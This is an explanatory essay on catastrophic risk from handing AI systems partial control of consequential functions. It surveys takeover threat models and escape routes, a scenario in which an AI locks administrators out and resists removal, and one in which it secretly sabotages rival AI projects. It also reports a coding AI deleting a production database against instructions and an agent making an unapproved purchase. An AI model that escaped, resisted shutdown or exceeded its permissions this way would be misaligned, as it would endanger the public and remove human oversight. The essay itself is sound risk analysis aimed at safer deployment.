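# Catastrophic risk from handing partial power to AI systems that cannot dominate the world

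## What partial delegation and decisive strategic advantage mean

Partial delegation to AI means giving AI systems control over some consequential functions while people, or other systems, keep the rest. For example, electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and a grid operator could let an AI do the balancing by deciding which generators run and which districts lose power during a shortage. That AI could do a great deal of harm if it malfunctioned, if an intruder misused it, or if it pursued a goal the operator never intended. But it could not rule the world, because it has no army, engineers can still operate substation switches by hand, and it cannot reach other countries' grids.

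Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns systems strong enough to overpower everyone at once. How much danger remains when no AI is that strong is a separate question. It is confusing to discuss without fixed terms, because "control", "takeover" and "catastrophe" each have several meanings in this literature.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of an AI that has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so an AI that could take over the world but never tries still meets it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the world the AI is in. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let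 its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

In the classic takeover story, which Bostrom tells in the same book, researchers build an AI that eventually designs AI better than they do. It improves itself, and each improved version makes the next improvement, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. The AI escapes from its developers' computers onto the internet and secretly gathers money and influence. Once it is strong enough, it strikes, and humanity no longer dominates the Earth. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes two other routes to the same sudden jump in capability. Hardware might improve faster than software for years, so that whoever finally found the right algorithm could immediately run thousands or millions of AIs on existing machines. Or AIs might design faster hardware, use it to finish the next design sooner,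 and continue until they hit physical limits.

Part of the story's appeal is that it simplifies an AI's decision about whether to go rogue. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what the AI would have to weigh: its chance of success, what would happen to it if it failed, what it would have to do along the way, and how well it could do by behaving. If it can take over easily and by many routes, most of these factors hardly matter. It is unlikely to fail, and if it has scruples about one route, it can use another. It only has to prefer ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities rose very fast. But he doesn't think it obvious, because many somewhat weaker AIs would already exist by then, and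 people would have set some of them to work on security and oversight.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, thought that requiring world domination was needlessly strict. In Sotala (2024), *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish version of a book chapter, he imagines an AI that attacks to destroy human civilisation. The attack kills humanity, or a large part of it, and destroys the AI as well. The AI never had a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defined it, but it would be very odd to deny that this was a catastrophe. Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for cases like this. His English summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines it as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society".

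Sotala also had a practical reason. If planning focuses only on AI capable of world domination, anyone who finds that far-fetched may dismiss the whole subject. Some defences might also keep an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions. He still grants that planning for the strongest case makes sense, since safeguards that hold against an AI capable of world domination would most likely hold against a weaker one.

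It takes less power to destroy much of the world than to dominate it. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, yet neither country dominates the world. Both definitions also include the words "and other advantages", which are important for partial delegation because an advantage can come from holding the right position. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a third world war. So an AI could have a major strategic advantage simply because somebody gave it the controls, though the argument that partial power is enough for catastrophe needs more steps than this one.

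### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. The figure is an arbitrary convention from earlier work on global risks, but a fixed threshold keeps the term from covering every expensive accident. In one attack on the Ukrainian grid, reported in 2016, malware disconnected three substations and left about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people without electricity. That attack was serious but fell far below the threshold. A grid-balancing AI would presumably cause a catastrophe only through an outage wide and long enough that water, food supply and hospitals also failed.

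An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction is the obvious example, but Bales (2025) repeats two of Ord's examples in which people survive: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not existential, because humanity could still recover and choose what came next. Permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but lose their influence over the future, is a harder case. Carlsmith treats the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise of his argument, so a reader can accept that disempowerment might happen and still dispute how bad it would be.

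How many people an event harms is therefore a separate question from how long the harm lasts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss-of-control events by both severity and persistence. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can still contain, possibly with great difficulty. It starts at the level of economic harm that US agencies use to define a national-level event, which is far less severe than ten million deaths. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. A bounded loss of control is therefore not always a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is not always existential. A catastrophe could still become existential over time, because, as Sotala warns, it might weaken institutions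 and long-term planning so much that the next out-of-control AI project does even more damage.

### Granted, seized and advisory power

An AI's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it ought to act. The grid AI's principal is the company that operates the grid. The term comes from the study of human organisations, where the principal-agent problem arises whenever someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its principals did not intend. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from another source of harm, which they call pure malfunctions and expect to occur occasionally even if the alignment problem were solved.

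Delegation assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the result, as well as work, according to Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly describes a principal that transfers to an agent a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and retains the authority that its mandate records. Delegation is partial when the AI's authority has such bounds and somebody else has real control of what lies beyond them.

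Power that people hand over in this way is granted power. They may grant it for profit, under pressure from competitors, or because they trust the system. An AI seizes power when it takes control that nobody gave it. The AI in the classic story does this when it escapes, for instance by exploiting a weakness in its developers' security or persuading an employee to let it out.

Less obviously, an AI can hold power as an adviser if its advice determines the decision even though it has no formal right to decide anything. Sotala, in another post of the 2016 series, describes how people might formally remain part of the decision process but lack the time, motivation or confidence to check what the AI recommends, especially once it has a record of being right. He cites Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedure to the letter because nobody can then blame them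 for the outcome. Following the AI's advice would protect them even better. In his example, a corporation's AI adviser has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some evidence for the habit behind this, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotation is low-stakes work, and a board of directors has better reasons to check. Still, a little inconvenience was enough to produce some deference in the experiment, even without an intimidating record of success.

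Research on loss of control makes a related distinction between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction but concentrates on the active kind. Passive loss resembles granted and advisory power, and active loss resembles seizure, but the match isn't exact. A company that grants an AI authority over its warehouses hasn't lost control if it can take the authority back tomorrow. The routes can also overlap, since an AI with legitimate access to a firm's accounts could use them to acquire more power than anyone meant it to have.

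Authority is revocable if the principal can take it back in time and without intolerable losses. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software agents use their online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition of a delegation right because, it argues, delegation without it starts to look like giving the account away. That suits a legal right, but a definition meant to describe the world should leave revocability out, because delegations that nobody can undo are among those it most needs to cover. Revocability is also a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report* in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and which of the two applies can determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

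### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

A world is unipolar when one actor holds overwhelming power and multipolar when several hold comparable power. The extreme case of a unipolar world is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton.

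"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe who holds power at the highest level, not how many AI systems there are. Bostrom stresses that a singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world government could run ten thousand separate AIs and the world would still be unipolar. Partial delegation can happen in either kind of world, but it is most often a worry about multipolar ones, where many companies and states each hand a few functions to their own AI systems. The definitions leave open how that compares with takeover by one AI.

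### Four cases

If a hospital fills prescriptions on a chatbot's recommendation, this is partial delegation even though doctors sign every prescription, because they sign without reading. The chatbot has advisory power over a consequential function. A man who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, gets a wrong answer and falls ill hasn't delegated anything in this sense, because he made the decision himself and could have called a pharmacist.

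A firm that lets a trading agent commit its money without approving each order has delegated part of its business. In 2012 Knight Capital lost $440 million through a glitch in its trading software, which Sotala uses to show that companies will accept such risks if the profit is large enough. The loss hurt one firm, and a single agent of this kind has no major strategic advantage. The firm can revoke the agent's authority by switching it off, but the trades it has already made remain, so "revocable" delegation can still have irreversible effects. Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible task, along with deleting a database.

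Giving an AI the authority to launch a country's nuclear weapons is also partial delegation. It is rather narrow in the number of functions it covers, since people still run the economy, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Yet the AI has a major strategic advantage, because this one function is enough to kill far more than ten million people. The advantage isn't decisive, because the AI could start a war but has no means of governing what is left, and retaliation might well destroy the computers it runs on. The government can revoke the AI's authority at any time before a launch, but revoking it afterwards would not stop the missiles already in the air.

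A superintelligence that nobody can stop has a decisive strategic advantage, and this is no longer partial delegation. People might go on running the schools and railways, perhaps for centuries, but only as long as the AI allowed it, so they would have no real control over them. This is true even if the AI is perfectly kind, and regardless of how it gained its position. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google begins to make strategic decisions on an AI's advice. The advice is good, and the company grows too powerful for society to restrain. Meanwhile, code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages rival AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. Sotala classes the outcome as a decisive advantage held by the AI, although it is still officially an adviser. For most of the scenario, though, this was partial delegation inside one company, and Google could have stopped taking the advice.

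## The argument that partial power is enough for catastrophe

An AI that cannot take over the world could still cause a catastrophe if people put it in charge of the wrong function. Spelled out, the argument for this has four premises:

1. Control of some single functions is enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. People will give AI systems such control.
3. Some of those systems will malfunction, help someone do harm, or act against their principals.
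4. People will sometimes be unable to intervene in time.

The argument doesn't require superintelligence, and an AI with its own goals is only one possibility in premise 3. But the premises could all be true without any catastrophe. An AI in charge of something dangerous might malfunction only in harmless ways, or only when engineers are ready to step in. The conclusion follows only if a system fails seriously and people respond to that failure too late.

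How likely that is depends on what people delegate. They probably guard the most dangerous functions most carefully, which makes the coincidence rarer. But people often use an AI for its speed, and an AI that acts in milliseconds leaves them little time to step in.

### The case for and against each premise

Weapons are the clearest evidence that control of one function can be enough for catastrophe. Sotala cites nuclear arsenals and the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce roughly 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the world has escaped catastrophe from such weapons because of the values of the people in key positions. An AI in one of those positions might not share those values.

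Most functions are far less dangerous. A delivery network or a hospital's appointment system could go badly wrong without killing ten million people. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, but Sotala's 2018 chapter recorded no cyberattack that had directly caused deaths. Defenders of the premise can reply that it needs only a few dangerous functions, and that failures can spread. Electricity supports communications, which support the logistics that deliver food and medicine. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that failures can spread this way, but they insist that anyone who predicts such a cascade must identify the actual dependencies and explain why the backups would fail too. The premise is therefore well supported for weapons but much less so for civilian services.

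The argument assumes that people will hand AI systems functions that could kill millions. One reckless government or company is enough to make this premise true, even if all the others are careful. The handover may also happen one permission at a time, so that nobody ever decides on the whole of it. Stix and colleagues expect profit and competition to erode whatever limits people start with, and they think it implausible that society will keep AI out of such positions for good. They may be right, but this is a political forecast, and they give no probability for it. Aviation and nuclear power did develop standards and regulators for their hazards, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. This is also the premise that people can most directly make false, by refusing to hand over those functions.

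Making AI very reliable would help, but misuse, misalignment and malfunction need different remedies. A misused system may be working exactly as its developers intended, and a misaligned system may be highly reliable at pursuing the wrong goal. Stix and colleagues point out that nobody can rule out a malfunction that nobody has yet seen. Their example is a rare string of characters that users tried on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When a user asked what the string meant, the model explained the word "distribute". This error is far less serious than a grid failure, and it shows only that odd faults can go unnoticed until somebody happens on them. It is still an open empirical question how often a well-tested system in a critical role would fail catastrophically.

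The usual objection to premise 4 is that people can switch a computer off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works, particularly for a model running on known machines. It works less well if nobody notices the problem, if many copies are running in several organisations, or if a hospital needs the system to keep its patients alive. A company might have the legal right and physical access to shut a system down, but no acceptable way to operate without it. In one scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, which Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. The AI resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow drastically before people eventually take the systems offline.

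Defenders can answer some of this by pointing to automatic limits, which can halt a system before anyone understands what is wrong, as a fuse does. Whether people can intervene in time therefore depends partly on design, and the premise will hold for only some delegations.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala uses the idea of crucial capabilities to answer someone who accepts all four premises but suspects that only a superintelligence could do damage on this scale. The standard argument, he says, is that an AI could become superintelligent, which would let it take over the world. Superintelligence matters in that argument only because it is supposed to include the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were hopeless at everything else.

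An AI needs fewer abilities to cause a catastrophe than to take over the world. According to Sotala, an AI poses a catastrophic risk if its offensive ability in at least one domain is good enough to beat the existing defences. He discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and assumes that there are other such domains. Because the threshold depends on the defences, no fixed test score can mark it. For example, the same skill at designing pathogens is more dangerous when vaccine production is slow.

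One crucial capability can also help an AI obtain another. An AI that is good at persuasion could recruit people with the skills it lacks, and persuading a single head of state might be enough. An AI that is good at hacking could find material for blackmail.

Sotala uses the idea to answer critics who dismiss worries about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. It does have many dimensions, but an AI needs to excel only in the ones that matter for harm. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that such capabilities could appear at any point between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and superintelligence.

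Delegation lowers the requirement further. An AI that already runs the grid doesn't have to defeat the power company's security, as an intruder would. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate intelligence from authority, because a system of modest ability can have large effects in a critical role, while a brilliant one may have little influence outside the laboratory where people use it. They caution that showing a system to be influential doesn't show that it will do harm.

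### Many paths and their combined probability

Sotala introduced crucial capabilities as part of a reply to a common criticism. Critics grant that a particular takeover story is plausible, point out that it isn't inevitable, and reject one of its key assumptions. They then discard the whole analysis. Sotala agrees that specific stories carry many burdensome details, each of which makes the story less likely. His response is to list alternatives at each point:

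| Feature of the scenario | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Level of advantage | Decisive; major |
| Capability at which the AI stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Rapid rise of a single AI, through spare hardware, faster hardware or better AI design; collective rise of many AIs; crucial capabilities (biological, cyber, social or other); gradual shift in power |
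| Route to autonomy | Escape, by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness; voluntary release, for economic, criminal, ethical or desperate reasons, or because people believe the AI is weak or has good values; official confinement with effective control |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

In a collective rise, many AIs trade and share ideas with one another much faster than they could with people, until together they outpace humanity. The scenario closest to partial delegation is Sotala's gradual takeover, which combines a major advantage, a gradual shift in power, release for economic reasons and several AIs. Companies, governments and individuals turn functions over to AI systems because it pays. They know this is risky, but they have already built a great deal around the systems.

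The most specific categories in the table combine in 324 ways, even without the row on cooperation. That number isn't evidence of high risk, because some combinations make little sense and anyone can turn one path into ten by describing it in more detail.

Sotala builds on a fault tree by Barrett and Baum, a diagram of the conditions for a disaster. At the top of their tree, catastrophe requires both that an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and that it acts unsafely, so preventing either one prevents the catastrophe. Sotala adds branches below the first condition and joins them with "or", so blocking one branch leaves the others open. His list is incomplete because he sets aside accidents caused by an AI that intends to cooperate, which are central to the worry about delegation.

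Suppose there are five paths, each with a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one hidden fact determines whether all five lead to catastrophe or none do, the total is only 2%. The total can be at most 10%, and only if no two paths can both lead to catastrophe.

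Reality is probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be a 10% chance that developers never learn to make AI dependable. If they never learn, each path has an independent 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if they do, the chance is zero. Each path still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is now 6.7%.

There are good reasons to expect such links. Sotala notes in an earlier post that an AI which had slowly accumulated power might then find a way to make itself far more capable, so one path can lead to another. Sienicki and Sienicki also do not assume independence, since competition between companies could weaken the safeguards against both misuse and malfunction.

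So a list of alternatives is a good answer to a critic who finds one step of one story far-fetched, but not to one who rejects something that all the paths share. If governments and companies refused to give AI control of dangerous functions, no path that starts with them doing so could occur. An AI could then do this kind of harm only by seizing control or by steering people through its advice.

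Shared causes make a catastrophe less likely but several simultaneous ones more likely, and those would presumably be harder to recover from. With five independent paths that each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance that two or more happen is about 0.4%. If shared causes mean that either all five happen or none do, that chance is 2%.

### Published scenarios and the "state of vulnerability"

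Another complaint is that the paths, however many there are, are too vague to assess. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to a catastrophic threat. A review by Stix and colleagues supports this complaint. In 130 academic, think-tank and government works, they found 40 scenarios that described a loss of control in causal detail, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

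Stix and colleagues used the 12 to support their classification, which has three degrees. The mildest is deviation, in which an AI briefly departs from what people intended and they can stop it cheaply, as when a coding AI wiped a production database after people had told it to change nothing. The next is bounded loss of control, which people can still contain, and the most severe is strict loss of control, which is permanent. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, the highest economic threshold in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation.

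Each scenario then received a score on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is under way, excluding any repair afterwards. Both scales are logarithmic and run from 0 to 100, where 100 represents $550 trillion in damage. A tenfold rise in damage adds about 7 points, and the $1.4 billion line sits at 62.

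Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as bounded, four as strict and none as deviations. Damage ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Two of the bounded scenarios were about critical infrastructure, two about engineered pandemics, and one each about war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. All four strict scenarios were about extinction.

Stix and colleagues had no separate way to measure persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for it as for severity. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, and the graph can't show whether severe events also tend to be persistent. It also can't show harm that is mild but very hard to stop, which is what one might expect from dependence on AI. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence may differ, and list such cases as a topic for further research.

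The selection of scenarios is also a problem. Stix and colleagues filtered scenarios for concreteness, which may favour extinction because, as they point out, the damage from it is unusually easy to estimate. They exclude human disempowerment, and about half of their damage estimates rest on their own rough calculations. More fundamentally, the 12 scenarios come from the literature, so they are evidence about what researchers write down. That eight of them are bounded doesn't make bounded loss of control twice as likely as the strict kind, and Stix and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of them.

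Their more ambitious claim concerns a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state once an advanced AI has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears, either misalignment or a pure malfunction. They compare this to sitting on a powder keg. The state can arise because people give an AI too much access or because an AI gets around its limits.

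In terms of the four premises, the state of vulnerability roughly combines dangerous control with people's inability to intervene, and the catalyst corresponds to the failure. Stix and colleagues argue that most futures in which society remains in this state eventually lead to loss of control. Harm may follow at once, or it may stay "suspended" for years because safeguards hold or because the AI is still accumulating resources. Each change to the AI or its surroundings brings another chance of failure.

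Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is enough, so the claim that it needs only a catalyst is partly true by definition. Their substantive claim, that a catalyst will come sooner or later, depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance over a century is about 63%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year as people find and fix faults, the total never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues are surely right that nobody could prove such a system safe in advance. From this they recommend, as a precaution, that people assume a loss of control will come, which may be a sensible way to plan but isn't an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

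### When a catastrophe becomes existential

Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths, a little over 0.1 per cent of the world's population. The argument so far contains no reason why humanity would fail to recover from a loss of that size, or a much larger one.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate burden of proof. They lay out an illustrative chain in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. The outcome is existential only if efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters then fail too. Every link needs its own argument, because evidence for one does little to support the next. For example, studies of power grids may show that blackouts spread without showing that survivors could never restore power.

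Recovery would mean something different for each of three permanent outcomes. Extinction requires the death of every human, including people in remote places who hardly depend on electricity or trade, so an AI that wrecked global institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A long collapse isn't necessarily irreversible, since a society that has failed to rebuild after fifty years might still manage it after three hundred. Permanent disempowerment can leave people prosperous, so recovery would mean regaining influence, and the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to do that.

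Sienicki and Sienicki express total existential risk as the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that a permanent outcome accompanies it, plus the chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. They offer no estimates. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes in 95% of catastrophes, catastrophes add 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. The last term is needed because people could lose their influence gradually, without any disaster.

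Sotala warns that one catastrophe could weaken institutions and so make the next AI failure worse. He bases this warning on the idea of "global turbulence", a term he takes from Bostrom and colleagues. Suppose an AI-related failure kills twenty million people and several governments fall. The survivors still have computers and engineers, but nobody can inspect the remaining AI projects or enforce rules on them. If another AI then gets out of control, the response will be much weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that a society hit by any kind of disaster may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them where they are needed.

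Turbulence could also reduce the danger. A disaster that AI had obviously caused might persuade governments to take authority back from other AI systems, and damage to power plants or chip factories would slow the next AI project. Whether the danger rises or falls overall probably depends on what the disaster destroys. Losing the institutions that restrain AI while the AI industry survives looks much worse than losing both.

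Partial delegation also hinders recovery directly. If engineers have forgotten how to run the grid by hand because an AI has run it for twenty years, they will struggle to stop the AI when it fails and to restore power afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery often rely on the same people and institutions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent lines of defence.

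## Which conditions make a delegation dangerous

The four premises hold for some delegations and fail for others, depending mostly on six conditions: how much harm the function can do, how much the AI may do without asking, how fast it acts, how well people can see what it does, how carefully they check it, and whether they can undo its mistakes. Harm comes first because it limits how dangerous a delegation can be, whatever the other conditions are. For example, an AI that plays online chess is not dangerous even if it is fast, opaque and unsupervised.

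Three delegations differ on nearly all of these conditions. The first is the grid-balancing AI that can cut off whole districts. The second is Sotala's corporate adviser, which has never been wrong and which the board no longer contradicts. The third is a real pilot program in Utah, where Nolla Health's AI has been prescribing acne treatment to adults through an app since October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

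Oversight of the Utah AI loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

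### The harm the function can do

The harm a function can do is the worst that could plausibly follow if the AI used its position badly, for whatever reason. Stix and colleagues start from this in a framework for AI deployers. Researchers disagree about which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control and how strong those abilities would have to be. The framework therefore covers the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which a deployer can decide today, instead of abilities.

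An AI's deployment context is its task and the setting in which it works. For example, an army could use an AI only to scan and transliterate archived documents, or it could use one in a targeting system. Even if both were copies of the same model with the same faults, only the targeting copy could get people killed.

Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage and, because of complexity or lack of time, would be likely to spread before anyone could stop it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They advise deployers to establish whether a context is high-stakes, then look for ways a failure could spread to connected systems. Deployers can do this through threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong) and red teaming (having people deliberately try to make them go wrong). For a few uses,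 such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse to deploy AI whatever the benefits and safeguards.

The Utah pilot is about as far from that as medicine gets. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. A wrong prescription would most likely cause irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment. Even thousands of such mistakes, though a scandal, would fall far short of a catastrophe.

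The adviser is harder to classify. The board always follows its advice, so it could cause any harm the company is able to cause. That isn't much for a biscuit manufacturer, but it could be a great deal for a company that makes DNA to order. A deployer who looked only at the official use case would miss this difference, because it might be "strategic analysis" at both companies, which sounds harmless.

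### What the AI may do without asking

Affordances are the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions people have authorised it to take using those affordances. An AI might have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts, not publish them. Some affordances deserve particular care because an AI can use them to gain others. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI which can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate itself computing resources or raise its own level of access.

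They advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each affordance and to consider every action it would make possible. For permissions, they recommend the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security under which a system gets only the access its task requires. Deployers should also weigh what they gain from a broader permission against the oversight they lose. In both cases, deployers should allow for the possibility that a future AI will talk poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions.

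The harm an agent's mistake causes can depend on a single permission. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything, which makes unapproved purchases less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the agent had been able to browse but not pay, the same misjudgement could not have cost the user any money.

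Tomašev and colleagues propose finer limits on access in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. In areas such as health care and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only until the task ends, in some cases after a person has approved it. A permission could cover certain operations on certain rows of a database instead of the whole database. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent could pass on only the access needed for that part. Narrower access also limits misuse. An attacker can trick a system that holds valid credentials into misusing them, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. An intruder who can feed instructions to the grid AI may therefore be able to misuse its access without breaking into the grid itself.

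The grid operator could let its AI adjust generators within a fixed range and require an engineer's approval before the AI disconnects a district. These limits would make most of the AI's possible errors smaller, though they would not make it more reliable.

Utah uses the same approach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and limits Nolla's exemption to the services in its approved proposal. Any amendment must be in writing and signed by all parties. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI's output causes, which gives it a financial reason to stay careful.

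Permissions can still widen over time. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget reports her concern that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's AI is not allowed to start new prescriptions, but nine months after that pilot began, Utah let Nolla's AI do so for a far narrower set of conditions. The state decided this openly and with a different company, so it wasn't scope creep in Mello's sense, but it does show how quickly a government can become comfortable with granting the next permission.

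The adviser has no permissions, so it can't sign a contract or move money. By the standard of least privilege it is the safest of the three, which shows a serious gap in any approach that looks only at access.

### Speed compared with human reaction

Speed makes a delegation dangerous when it leaves people too little time to notice a problem, understand it and respond before the damage is done. Suppose the grid AI wrongly orders half a region's power stations to shut down. If the order is part of tomorrow's schedule, an engineer has all evening to spot it, but if the same AI, with the same permissions, gives the order to take effect at once, the power goes out before anyone has read it.

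People can compensate for an AI agent's speed by deciding on a response in advance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that automatically cancel an agent's permissions when monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. This works best where doing nothing is safe, as when a trading agent stops trading. A power grid needs balancing every second, so a circuit breaker there depends on a reliable backup controller to take over.

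The Utah AI is fast too, but the harm it could do is slow. In the second stage, a patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a doctor looks at the case, and for acne that is usually tolerable. The same weekly review would be useless for the grid. The adviser is the slowest of the three. Its board might have a month to consider each recommendation, which is plenty of time if anyone uses it. (Military commanders may have minutes or less.)

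### Visibility of the AI's conduct

An AI's conduct is visible if people can find out what it is doing, and preferably why, in time to act. Two AIs managing power grids might both save money by keeping fewer spare generators running. One displays the shrinking reserve in the control room, and an engineer objects within a week. The other reports only whether every district has power. Every district does for months, until a large power station fails on a cold evening and there is nothing to replace it.

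The operator of the second grid had what Tomašev and colleagues call outcome-level monitoring, which checks results, but lacked process-level monitoring, which follows how the AI gets them. They consider process-level monitoring essential for critical or long-running tasks. One way to do it is to read the reasoning the AI writes out, but they note that this reasoning doesn't always match what is going on inside the model.

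An operator sees less of the work when its AI delegates to other AIs. If the grid AI buys demand forecasts from another company's agent, which buys weather data from a third company's agent, the grid operator may have no contract with the weather agent and be unable to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one below it and pass a signed report upwards. The operator would then rely on the grid AI's ability to judge forecasters, and somebody would have to certify that ability. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person to renew its authority.

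In Utah, review drops to a 10% sample of the AI's prescriptions in the last stage. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong. If the doctor recognises any mistake in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is about 41% in one month and about 79% over three months. That would be far too slow for a dangerous drug. It is more defensible here because a doctor also reviews every reported side effect, so the sample mainly has to catch harm that patients don't notice or report.

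Directors read the adviser's recommendations at every meeting, but they can't see which options it considered and left out. A board that chooses between two plans may feel that it is making the decision, even though the adviser has already discarded eight others.

### Quality of human review

Human review protects against an AI's bad decisions only if the reviewer would catch and stop them. Two hospitals could give the same AI the same permissions and require a doctor to sign each prescription. If the doctors at only one hospital read what they sign, only that hospital has a safeguard.

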